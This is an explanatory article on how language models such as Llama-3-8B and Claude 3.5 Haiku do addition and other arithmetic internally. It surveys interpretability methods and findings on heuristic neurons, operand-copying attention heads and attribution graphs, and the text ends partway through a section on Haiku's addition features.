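# How language models add and compare numbers through several partial mechanisms at once

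## What happens inside a language model when it answers a sum in one step?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most can also do simple arithmetic, such as continuing "36+59=" with "95", although nobody programmed them to add. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies during training. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, and even the developers cannot read them directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them by working out what each part of the network does. Arithmetic is well suited to this research because each question has one right answer and researchers can generate as many questions as they like.

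A network could get from "36+59=" to "95" in at least three ways. It might have stored the sum, much as a person knows that 7 times 8 is 56 without working it out. There are 500,500 ordered sums in which both operands (the numbers being added) and the answer lie between 0 and 999, so a network with billions of parameters could plausibly store the full table. It might instead use the school method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Or it might apply several rough rules at once, none of them enough alone. For example, if one part of the network narrows the total to between 88 and 97 and another fixes the last digit as 5, only 95 fits both. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied used a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules whose effects add up, rather than a table or a general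 procedure.

### From text to a next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, symbols or numbers. In Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta used in much of this research, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. So "36+59=" becomes four tokens (36, +, 59 and =) after a marker for the start of the text, with no separate tokens for the digits 3 and 6, and the answer is one token too. Before training, the token for 36 is only an entry in a vocabulary, and the model has to learn any connection between it and the digit 6 or the token for 37.

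The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B, the version with 8 billion parameters. That vector then travels through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own. Because layers add to it, layer 25 can still use a partial result from layer 15.

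Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads (32 in Llama-3-8B), and each head copies a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions, often almost entirely from one of them. Because heads can't copy from later positions, the vector at "36" contains nothing about 59, while the vector at "=" can contain information about the whole sum.

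The other half of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. It consists of many neurons, roughly 14,000 per layer in Llama-3-8B. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a pattern of its own and, if the match is good, fires and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In symbols, leaving out constant terms,

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ *Hᵢ* **v**ᵢ, with *Hᵢ* = σ(*x* · **k**ᵢ)

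where **k**ᵢ is the pattern that neuron *i* detects, **v**ᵢ is the vector it writes, and σ is a function that damps weak matches. (Llama's neurons multiply two such matches together to get *Hᵢ*, but the sum has the same form.) The activity *Hᵢ* changes from prompt to prompt; the vector **v**ᵢ does not. A neuron with an activity of 3 simply adds three times its vector.

After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position with one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives every token a score, the logit, and a formula known as softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

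P(*t*) = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ)

The probabilities of the possible answers relative to one another depend only on the differences between their logits. If the logit of "95" is 2 points above that of "94", then "95" is about 7.4 times as probable (*e*² ≈ 7.4). A neuron can therefore help without singling out the answer. If its vector raises the logit of every number in the nineties by the same amount, it doesn't separate 95 from 94, but it makes 85 and 105 less probable.

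A language model answers "36+59=" in a single forward pass, the computation that turns tokens into logits. It doesn't write down any digits along the way. If it uses a carry, an estimate or a last digit, that value has to exist as a pattern in the model's internal vectors, and finding it takes special tools.

### How researchers find the parts that matter

Activation patching swaps a piece of one computation into another. Run the model on "21+17=" and save the output of one MLP layer at the last position. Then run it on "36+59=" with that saved output in place of the layer's own. If "95" loses probability and "38" gains it, the layer carries something the answer depends on. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, scored swaps of this kind by averaging two relative changes, and later studies took over the measure:

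E = ½ [ (P\*(*r′*) − P(*r′*)) / P(*r′*) + (P(*r*) − P\*(*r*)) / P\*(*r*) ]

Here *r* is the original answer (95), *r′* is the answer to the other sum (38), and the star marks probabilities after the swap. For example, using invented figures, if the probability of "38" rises from 1% to 5% and that of "95" falls from 90% to 60%, the two terms are 4 and 0.5, and E is 2.25.

In ablation, researchers instead take a component out by setting its activity to zero or, less disruptively, to its average over many sums. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4.0 on "36+59=" and 0.5 on average. Mean ablation fixes it at 0.5, so it no longer carries any information about this sum. If the model then gets 70 out of 100 sums right, down from 99, the neuron mattered. If accuracy doesn't change, the neuron may be idle, or another component may be doing the same job.

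Researchers use a linear probe to test what information is present at some point in the network. The probe is a simple classifier, trained separately on residual-stream vectors from many solved sums to pick the answer out of, say, 1,000 candidates. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand tries. If the probe identifies 95 from the vector after layer 20, and does as well on sums that were not in its training data, this shows that the answer is there in a readable form. The logit lens is a related method that requires no training. It applies the model's own output step to a middle layer, as if the computation had stopped there.

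However, a model may not use a component's output even when the right answer can be read from it. *All for One*, a 2025 study of Llama-3-8B by Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, found only two attention heads whose output consistently gave the right answer under the logit lens, head 3 of layer 26 and head 18 of layer 28. Both attended mainly to the start-of-text marker, not to the numbers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports removal tests on heads with the same labels, and accuracy stayed at 100% without either one. In that study, the MLP with the strongest readable answer, in layer 31, was also redundant. Such components may only repeat or sharpen a result that earlier layers have determined.

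A circuit is the subset of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task, and faithfulness measures how good an account it is. Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their candidate circuit and looked at the logit of the correct answer, divided by the highest logit of any token. Faithfulness is then

F = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where "nothing" is the value with every component ablated. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.968, then F = 0.768 / 0.8 = 0.96. The three scores here are made up, but 0.96 is the average faithfulness they reported for the arithmetic circuit of Llama-3-8B. It is a statement about logits on sums the model already gets right, since they kept only those, and it leaves open what the circuit does on the sums where the model fails.

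### Where the addition takes place

Stolfo and colleagues were the first to apply these tools to arithmetic in pretrained language models. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and patched each attention and MLP block at each position. The blocks that mattered most were the first MLP at the operands and, at the last token, the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the question and the later MLPs turn them into a result.

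Patching alone could not show which blocks carried the operands and which carried the result, because changing the operands usually changes the answer too. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that share an answer. For example, 25 and 7 make 32, and so do 14 and 18. Patching a block that holds the operands should still have a large effect, while patching one that holds the result should have hardly any. The attention blocks behaved much as before, but the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) from MLPs at the last token in the second half of the network fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, showed the same kind of drop, though LLaMA was tested only on one-digit answers because its number tokens are single digits. When GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, the same MLPs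 accounted for 8.7% of the effect, so their activity during arithmetic is not just what happens whenever a model outputs a number.

Nikankin and colleagues found the same layout in Llama-3-8B and identified the individual heads. Three are important for all four operations. Head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first operand, head 13 of layer 15 to the second, and head 2 of layer 2 to the operator, and each copies information from there to the last position. The circuit worked as well as before when the researchers blocked earlier positions from sending anything to the position a head reads from, so the information copied from "59" is about 59 and not 36. Of the model's more than a thousand heads, addition, subtraction and division need only six each, and multiplication needs 20. The first MLP layer adds information about each number before any of this copying. One of its neurons fires for numbers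 that end in 8, another for numbers above 100. Linear probes could recover the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on.

The model could still do some of the adding earlier, for example at the position of "59", which can already attend to "36+". Mamidanna and colleagues tested this with sums of three numbers, A+B+C, where a model might add A and B first and bring in C later. At each position, they replaced the vector after the first several layers with an average over many prompts that had the same token there but different numbers before it. The average for B = 59 still represents 59 as the second number in an addition, but contains no information about A. Llama-3-8B's performance held up when they did this for the first 15 layers, but collapsed when they added one more. They then blocked every position except the last from attending to any other number,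 and let the last position do so only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0). The remaining layers had to compute the answer from what was already at the last position. This reduced model, which they call All-for-One, still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the A+B+C sums that the full model gets right, so a running total of A+B at an earlier position is evidently not needed.

Layers 15 and 16 contain 64 attention heads in total. Removing the 59 least important ones, while leaving the rest of the model intact, left accuracy on A+B+C at 98.8%. The five remaining heads include the two operand-copying heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found.

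The boundary looks just as sharp in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026), which took pairs of three-digit sums and overwrote the residual stream of one with that of the other, either at the last position or at all the others. Up to layer 16, overwriting the other positions made the model give the donor sum's answer about 99% of the time, and overwriting the last position never did. From layer 17 on, the results were reversed. Switching off all attention from layer 18 upward left accuracy at 99.9% or better, but starting at layer 17 destroyed it. Yan counts layers from 1 and Mamidanna and colleagues count from 0, so Yan's layer 17 is their layer 16, and the two studies agree that this is the last layer in which attention is indispensable, after which the MLPs finish the sum without it.

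All-for-One works less well on other tasks and models. On two-number problems in Llama-3-8B, it kept 85% of correct additions but only 71% of correct multiplications. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which are much worse at arithmetic to begin with, needed seven or eight transfer layers instead of two and still kept only about 62% to 65% of their correct additions. The worst failure was on word problems about John's and Jane's cookies, which the full Llama-3-8B answered correctly 99.8% of the time and the stripped-down version almost never did.

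All-for-One probably fails on word problems because it lacks the earlier steps of reading the story and finding which numbers to add. Later evidence suggests that the addition itself probably uses much the same machinery as in other formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. In Llama-3-8B, a probe for the answer first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 in all three formats, and many of the important late MLP neurons were the same. When the model solved a problem in one format but missed it in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in the equation format.

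*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports a similar picture in a different model family. It applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, on prompts like "Please calculate 143 + 81 =". Number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9, which may mean that the model had by then represented the type of answer needed. The correct number emerged from about layer 26 for sums below 100, and only around layers 35 to 40 for larger sums. Operands appeared as the top-ranked token after attention blocks but never after MLPs. In 64% of cases only one of the two operands appeared, and the researchers suggest that the model treats one operand as an argument and transforms the other, as a function would. That may be so, but the logit lens detects only what already resembles an output token, so it would miss a second operand stored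 in another format. The researchers found no such division between attention and MLPs in GPT-2 XL, which got 8% of the small sums right and none of the large ones. A comparison of only two models, very different in size, cannot show whether the missing division explains the poor arithmetic.

The small transformer in *Assign and Add* (2026) has the same arrangement. In its second layer, the "=" position attends to the two operands, and the MLP then adds them. The sums wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. The late timing, at least, does not depend on Llama's whole-number tokens either. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) probed Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers digit by digit. The probes recovered the digits of a sum barely better than chance through the early and middle layers, before accuracy jumped.

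## What do the individual neurons respond to, and does the model need them?

Once attention has copied both operands to the last position, the late MLP layers turn them into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons of these layers one at a time. In Llama-3-8B, only a few neurons in each layer had much effect. They ranked the neurons separately for each operation, kept the top 200 per layer (about 1.5% of the total), and mean-ablated the rest. This left 3,200 neurons per operation to explain, across 16 layers. Faithfulness stayed high after the ablation. With all its MLP neurons in place, the circuit's faithfulness ranges from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

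A month earlier, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) had reported a similar concentration for one-digit problems. The neurons that mattered most for "3+5=" all promoted the tokens "8" and "eight", and disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced accuracy by only 3.9%. But a neuron for "8" could belong to a stored table or to a more general method, and one-digit sums have too few possible answers to distinguish the two as well as larger numbers do.

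Single neurons are a reasonable place to start with arithmetic, although some researchers doubt they are worth explaining because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. These researchers prefer to train an additional network that breaks a layer's activity into cleaner features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on grammar rather than arithmetic, using subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits made of plain neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits made of learned features, and about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour.

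### The neurons behind "226−68="

To find out what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on problems with operands from 0 to 300 and plotted the neuron's activity on a grid, with one operand along each side. A neuron that depends only on the first operand produces stripes parallel to one side, and a neuron that depends on the sum produces diagonal bands. They also applied the logit lens to the neuron's output vector to see which number tokens it promotes.

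The running example is "226−68=", with the answer 158. Neuron 12439 of layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. This favors 158 over 58 or 258, but not over 157. Neuron 360 of layer 16 responds when the second operand ends in 8, as 68 does. The tokens it promotes most, such as 369, 271 and 918, have no obvious connection with the answer. Other neurons respond when the first operand is even, as 226 is.

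The problem does not fit the pattern of neuron 1647 in layer 29, which responds to results that are multiples of 8 and promotes 192, 384 and 288. It also does not fit neuron 8806 in layer 30, which responds to two identical operands and promotes 0 most strongly. None of these neurons can single out 158. According to Nikankin and colleagues, each neuron whose pattern fits the problem adds a little to the logit of 158, and together these additions raise it above the logit of every other number.

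The researchers call neuron 12439 a direct heuristic because its activity depends on both operands and its vector promotes plausible results. Indirect heuristics, such as neuron 360, respond to one operand and often write information for later layers to use. An example from addition is neuron 1463 of layer 17, which responds when an operand leaves remainder 2 after division by 5. Two such operands would give a sum ending in 4 or 9, but nearly all of the neuron's top tokens end in 2 (542, 792, 372, 502), so it seems to pass on a property of the operand.

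A neuron can detect that a result lies between 150 and 180 before the model has worked out the exact result, because a rough estimate is enough. In Llama, a neuron's activity is the product of two matches. Suppose that one match equals the estimated difference minus 150, and the other equals 180 minus the estimated difference. For 226−68, the two values are 8 and 22, and the neuron fires strongly. For a difference of 140, the first value is −10, which the damping function reduces to almost nothing, so the neuron barely fires. These formulas are illustrative and don't describe how neuron 12439 is wired.

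By looking through many of these grids, the researchers arrived at five types of heuristic:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Residue | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | the first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the ones place, as in 152 |
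| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | 84−84, for which the neuron promotes 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of two to four unrelated values | the result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The residue type covers remainders after division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. It leaves out division by 10 because that remainder is just the number's last digit, which counts as a digit pattern. Few people would think of using some of these rules. In multiplication, for example, neuron 9988 of layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most, from 364 to 975, are all multiples of 13.

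### Matching neurons to rules

With 3,200 neurons for each operation, the researchers needed an automatic way to assign the labels. For each neuron and each candidate rule, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Measure the neuron's activity on every problem in the grid.
2. If the rule is a direct heuristic, multiply each activity by the logit that the neuron's vector gives to the correct answer. The product is the neuron's contribution to that answer.
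3. List the problems that satisfy the rule, and call their number *k*.
4. List the *k* problems with the highest values for this neuron.
5. Divide the number of problems on both lists by *k*. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For example, about 4,200 subtraction problems in the grid satisfy the rule "result between 150 and 180", so a neuron gets that label if at least about 2,500 of its own top 4,200 problems have results in that range. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by checking by hand how many wrong and missed labels different thresholds produced.

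The same threshold is strict for some rules and lenient for others. Only about 9% of the subtractions with a non-negative answer have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron with no relation to that rule would score about 0.09. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron with no relation to that rule would score about 0.5. The labels are also approximate, because the procedure tries only a sample of the possible ranges. For example, a neuron that fires for operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

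The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers inspected the rest by hand and found no clear patterns. The labelled share is high partly because the list of rules is long. The residue type alone contains 83 conditions, and each can apply to an operand or to the result. One neuron can also have several labels.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried the same overlap test with a much shorter list containing only the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result. The test labelled only 66 of the 320 most important addition neurons in Llama-3-8B. Yet a linear classifier using the activity of all 320 neurons identified each digit with more than 90% accuracy. Many of the neurons evidently carry some information about a digit but don't respond to it cleanly enough to pass the test individually.

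The important neurons differ somewhat between operations. Nikankin and colleagues estimate that roughly 45% are unique to each operation, based on an average overlap of 54% between the neuron sets of two operations. That overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with an overlap of 54% share about 2,240, or 70% of each set. Addition and subtraction, for instance, probably share more of their important neurons than the 45% figure suggests.

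### What happens when the neurons are removed

A neuron can respond to a pattern without contributing anything the model needs. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model needs these neurons by setting to zero all those labeled with a given rule. For each rule, they used 100 problems that satisfy it and 100 that do not. Accuracy on the problems that satisfy the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on the other problems.

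The model therefore needs these neurons, but it can usually answer correctly without any one group. The researchers explain this partly by noting that some neurons don't respond to every problem their label covers, so removing them doesn't affect the problems they miss. They also note that each problem fits several rules, so when the "even first operand" neurons are removed, the range and digit neurons still raise the logit of the answer.

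A second experiment removed neurons from several groups at once. For each problem, the researchers listed all the rules that its operands and correct result satisfy. For "226−68=", these would include an even first operand, a second operand ending in 8 and a result between 150 and 180. They then switched off the neurons with the highest scores for those rules, up to a fixed number. For comparison, they switched off equally many neurons whose rules the problem does not satisfy. Removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more, so the labels predict which neurons a problem depends on. The result held in all four models studied (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J), and the effect was stronger in Llama-3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint examined.

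Du and colleagues obtained a similarly large effect by removing the same set of neurons for every sum. When they zeroed their 320 addition neurons, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they zeroed 320 random neurons instead, accuracy was 92.1%.

A model can fail at arithmetic for many reasons after neurons are ablated, so Du and colleagues tried to produce specific wrong answers. To turn 120+16=136 into 137, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 and set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their average activity on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this changed the last digit as intended in 81.4% of cases. The success rate was 68.1% for the tens digit, and only 39.0% for the hundreds digit even with 100 neurons of each kind. It also varied a good deal between digits. Changing a final 0 to 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to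 4 worked 29.9% of the time. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the last digit changed as intended in about half of cases. These targeted errors are better evidence that the neurons carry information about the last digit than a loss of accuracy would be.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. They tested the model on sums of numbers from 1 to 100. They first located the part of the residual stream that determines the answer, then picked out the layer 18 neurons whose vectors point into it. Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors came on sums of two large numbers. The researchers did not use a list of heuristics to select the 28 neurons, but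 these neurons also respond to simple numerical patterns, firing at regular intervals as the sum increases.

Two of the 28 neurons respond to parity (whether numbers are odd or even). One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other fires when two even numbers make an even sum. On questions about months, removing just these two neurons moved probability from the right answer to the months next to it, which have the opposite parity. This would be expected if other neurons already determine roughly where the answer lies.

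### Why the model still gets some problems wrong

Llama-3-8B answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications correctly when the operands are at most 300. A procedure like the school method would always give the right answer if carried out correctly. The bag of heuristics could fail because some problems fit too few rules, or because the neurons that should help do not fire or do not raise the correct answer's score enough.

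Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones fitted more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer, multiplying each neuron's activity on the problem by the logit its vector gives to that answer. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. They conclude that most errors come from weak promotion of the correct answer. For example, a neuron for even first operands may fire on most such problems but not on "226−68=".

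The difference and the sample were both small. The measure also covers only the correct answer, but the model's choice depends on whether another number gets a higher logit. The model could make an error because the neurons promote 148 too strongly, even if they promote 158 as much as usual.

The steering experiments are consistent with weak or misdirected promotion. Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer in 388 of the ones-digit cases that Du and colleagues examined, and they corrected 213 of these by changing the activity of the top 50 neurons. But their method both strengthens one digit and suppresses another, so it can't show whether the model had promoted the right digit too weakly or promoted a wrong one.

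### Do the labels describe the model's own rules?

Nikankin and colleagues point out that people chose the five types, and that the model may divide up the work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) interprets the same neurons as parts of circuits that each handle one digit position. A neuron for results that leave remainder 4 after division by 5 responds to exactly the numbers that end in 4 or 9, so it could just as well belong to a circuit for the ones digit. A neuron for results from 200 to 290 could belong to a circuit for the higher digits. The evidence for this interpretation is a small qualitative study that the paper calls preliminary. The objection is still fair, because knowing when a neuron fires doesn't establish what larger computation it is part of.

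For the same reason, a label like "result between 240 and 270" does not show whether a neuron helps calculate the result or only responds to one that earlier layers have already calculated. Feucht and colleagues could control the answer through a small part of the residual stream just after layer 18. In Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues' probes, trained on equations, first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29. Neurons in the last few layers may therefore mostly refine a nearly finished answer and turn it into logits, though removing them would still cause errors.

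Researchers can avoid the human-made categories by looking for groups of neurons without specifying a task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text, mainly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical writing. For each text, they recorded the neurons that most influenced the next token, then searched for neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They found one group of eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19, that is active when the model adds numbers.

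In one example, a text mentions 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, and the model must predict the number of remaining cases. It normally predicts "three" with a probability of 0.88. Without the eight neurons, its top prediction becomes "four". On a range of addition prompts, the model's prediction hardly changed when the researchers kept these neurons and removed nearly all the others in the same two layers. A separate group of 42 neurons supports multiplication, including conversions from kilometres to miles.

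So a search with no list of numerical rules also found small sets of arithmetic neurons at about the same depth. Human choices still partly shaped the search, since the researchers added 500,000 texts for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. The groups also explain only part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new texts, a group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer.

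The bag-of-heuristics account has two further limits. First, as Nikankin and colleagues accept, models with a token for each digit might work differently. The school method depends on separating the digits, and Llama's whole-number tokens keep them together. Second, the account covers only problems that the model answers correctly. This excludes few problems for Llama-3-8B, but Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J does about as badly. Their scores of 75% and 64% on division are less impressive than they look, because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

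### The same problem as an equation, a program or a story

Nikankin and colleagues tested only bare equations. If the neurons respond to numbers regardless of how they are written, they should also be active when the same problem appears in words. Stolfo and colleagues had found early signs of this in GPT-J. They ranked the 4,096 dimensions of an MLP layer's output, which they called neurons, by their effect on the answer. The top 400 for problems in digits had a 50% overlap with the top 400 for problems in number words. The overlap was 22% to 23% between arithmetic and retrieving a number from the prompt, and 9% to 10% between arithmetic and factual questions, as expected by chance.

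Naganna and colleagues repeated the comparison for individual neurons in three Llama 3 models. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as Python code, 75.4% when they were written as equations and 65.3% when they were written as word problems. For each format and operation, the researchers ranked the neurons in the late layers by their effect on the answer and looked for those that all three formats shared. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included less important neurons, which tend to be more specific to one format.

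The shared neurons are also close to sufficient. The researchers mean-ablated all other MLP neurons from layer 16 on and left attention and the earlier layers intact. When the shared neurons were drawn from roughly the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, they restored nearly full faithfulness for addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more. In another experiment, removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

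Copying the activity of these same neurons from a successful run in another format repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions in equations. The top 50 or so neurons per layer were enough. The same transfer repaired 80% to 85% of multiplication failures and, when the successful run was a word problem, about 90% of division failures. Division results were less consistent when the successful run was code. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

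Naganna and colleagues infer that the model uses the same circuit in the format where it fails, and that it fails because the circuit is in a different state. This seems right but incomplete. The neurons in the successful run already carry the right answer, so it is not very surprising that copying their activity into the failed run also transfers the answer. The experiment doesn't explain why the activity in the failed run was wrong. The cause may be in earlier layers, where the model reads the problem and copies the operands.

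The researchers also labelled the shared neurons separately in each format, using the procedure and the 0.6 threshold of Nikankin and colleagues, but comparing broader families such as "result range" or "operand digit pattern". On average, only 30.6% of the neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows:

| Operation | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Same labels in all three formats | Expected by chance |
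|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Exact agreement is a strict test because most neurons can have several labels. If a neuron has the labels "result range" and "result digit pattern" in equations but only "result range" in word problems, it counts as a mismatch. A less strict measure divides the number of labels the two formats share by the number that appear in either, which gives 0.5 for this neuron. Agreement by this measure averaged 0.75. In one comparison for multiplication it was 0.76, but randomly shuffled labels scored 0.57, so part of the agreement only reflects how common some labels are.

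The neurons are therefore more stable across formats than their labels. Some mismatches may come from the threshold, since a neuron that scores 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another gets the label only in the first, even though its score barely changes. Some neurons may also respond to different patterns in different formats. In either case, a label obtained from equations does not reliably describe what a neuron does in other formats.

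Llama-3.1-8B also uses its addition neurons for questions that don't look like sums. Feucht and colleagues asked it which month is six months after August. Nearly all the important neurons in layer 18 were among the 28 that serve ordinary addition. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from this question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It had apparently treated August as 8 and added 6. In the original question, later layers convert 14 into February. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the copied value gave the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

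Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied three models that accept both images and text. The five tasks included problems such as 56+14, written as text or shown in a picture. The circuits for the two versions of a task shared on average only 18% of their components. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, they shared 38%. Although most of the components there differed, they did similar work, since swapping the text circuit's components for the image circuit's had little effect on faithfulness. Swapping the components that process the picture or the text itself reduced faithfulness sharply.

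## Which pathways appear when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59?

Labels for single neurons do not show how the model turns information about the operands into information about the answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers that trace the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the method and applies it to "36+59=". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) follows the same addition features into other kinds of text.

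Both papers study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku gets every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 right and, like Llama 3, has a single token for each of these numbers. For comparison, the researchers also examined a smaller, 18-layer research model, which gets 98.6% of the sums right. The full prompt was "calc: 36+59=" because the research model does much better with the "calc:" prefix, though Haiku doesn't need it.

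### Replacing neurons with features

Anthropic's researchers are among those who prefer learned features to neurons. They think models probably represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over several neurons. They therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. The features described below are these units.

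Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In symbols,

**a**ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ **x**ₖ)

**ŷ**ₗ = Σ *D*ₖ→ₗ **a**ₖ, summed over all layers *k* up to *l*

where **x**ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, *E*ₖ holds the patterns that the layer's features detect, **a**ₖ is their activity, and *D*ₖ→ₗ holds the vectors they write to layer *l*. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are. The result, **ŷ**ₗ, is the transcoder's imitation of the real MLP output. Training reduces the difference between the two and also penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

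Features that write to many layers make the explanation shorter. If several layers in a row amplify the same signal, an analysis of neurons shows a long chain of near-copies, while one cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain. However, this means the causal steps in the transcoder don't quite match those in the model.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows which features were active on a particular prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the most likely output tokens. It also includes error nodes, which stand for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but including them makes the totals match the real model exactly on that prompt.

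Contributions only add up neatly if everything between two features is linear. The researchers therefore take the attention patterns from the model's real run and hold them fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The input to feature *t*, before its threshold, is the sum of all the contributions it receives. If one feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and another has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, they contribute 3 and 2. If these are the only inputs, *t* receives 5 and fires if its threshold is lower than that. (The numbers are invented.)

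Even a short prompt can produce a graph with too many connections to read. An automatic procedure removes the nodes that influence the answer least, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, and the simplified diagrams in the two papers show these groups.

### Reading features from 10,000 sums

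Researchers usually label a feature by looking at passages of text where it is active, so the label can be wrong. Addition allows a more complete check. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and plotted each feature's activity on the kind of grid that Nikankin and colleagues had used for neurons. This plot, which they call an operand plot, fully describes what the feature does at the "=" token for sums in this range.

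Most of the influential features belong to one of three kinds:

| Kind of feature | Pattern on the grid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add-function | Horizontal or vertical stripes | One operand ends in 9 |
| Lookup-table | Separate points or patches, sometimes repeating | One operand ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | Diagonal lines or bands | The sum ends in 5 |

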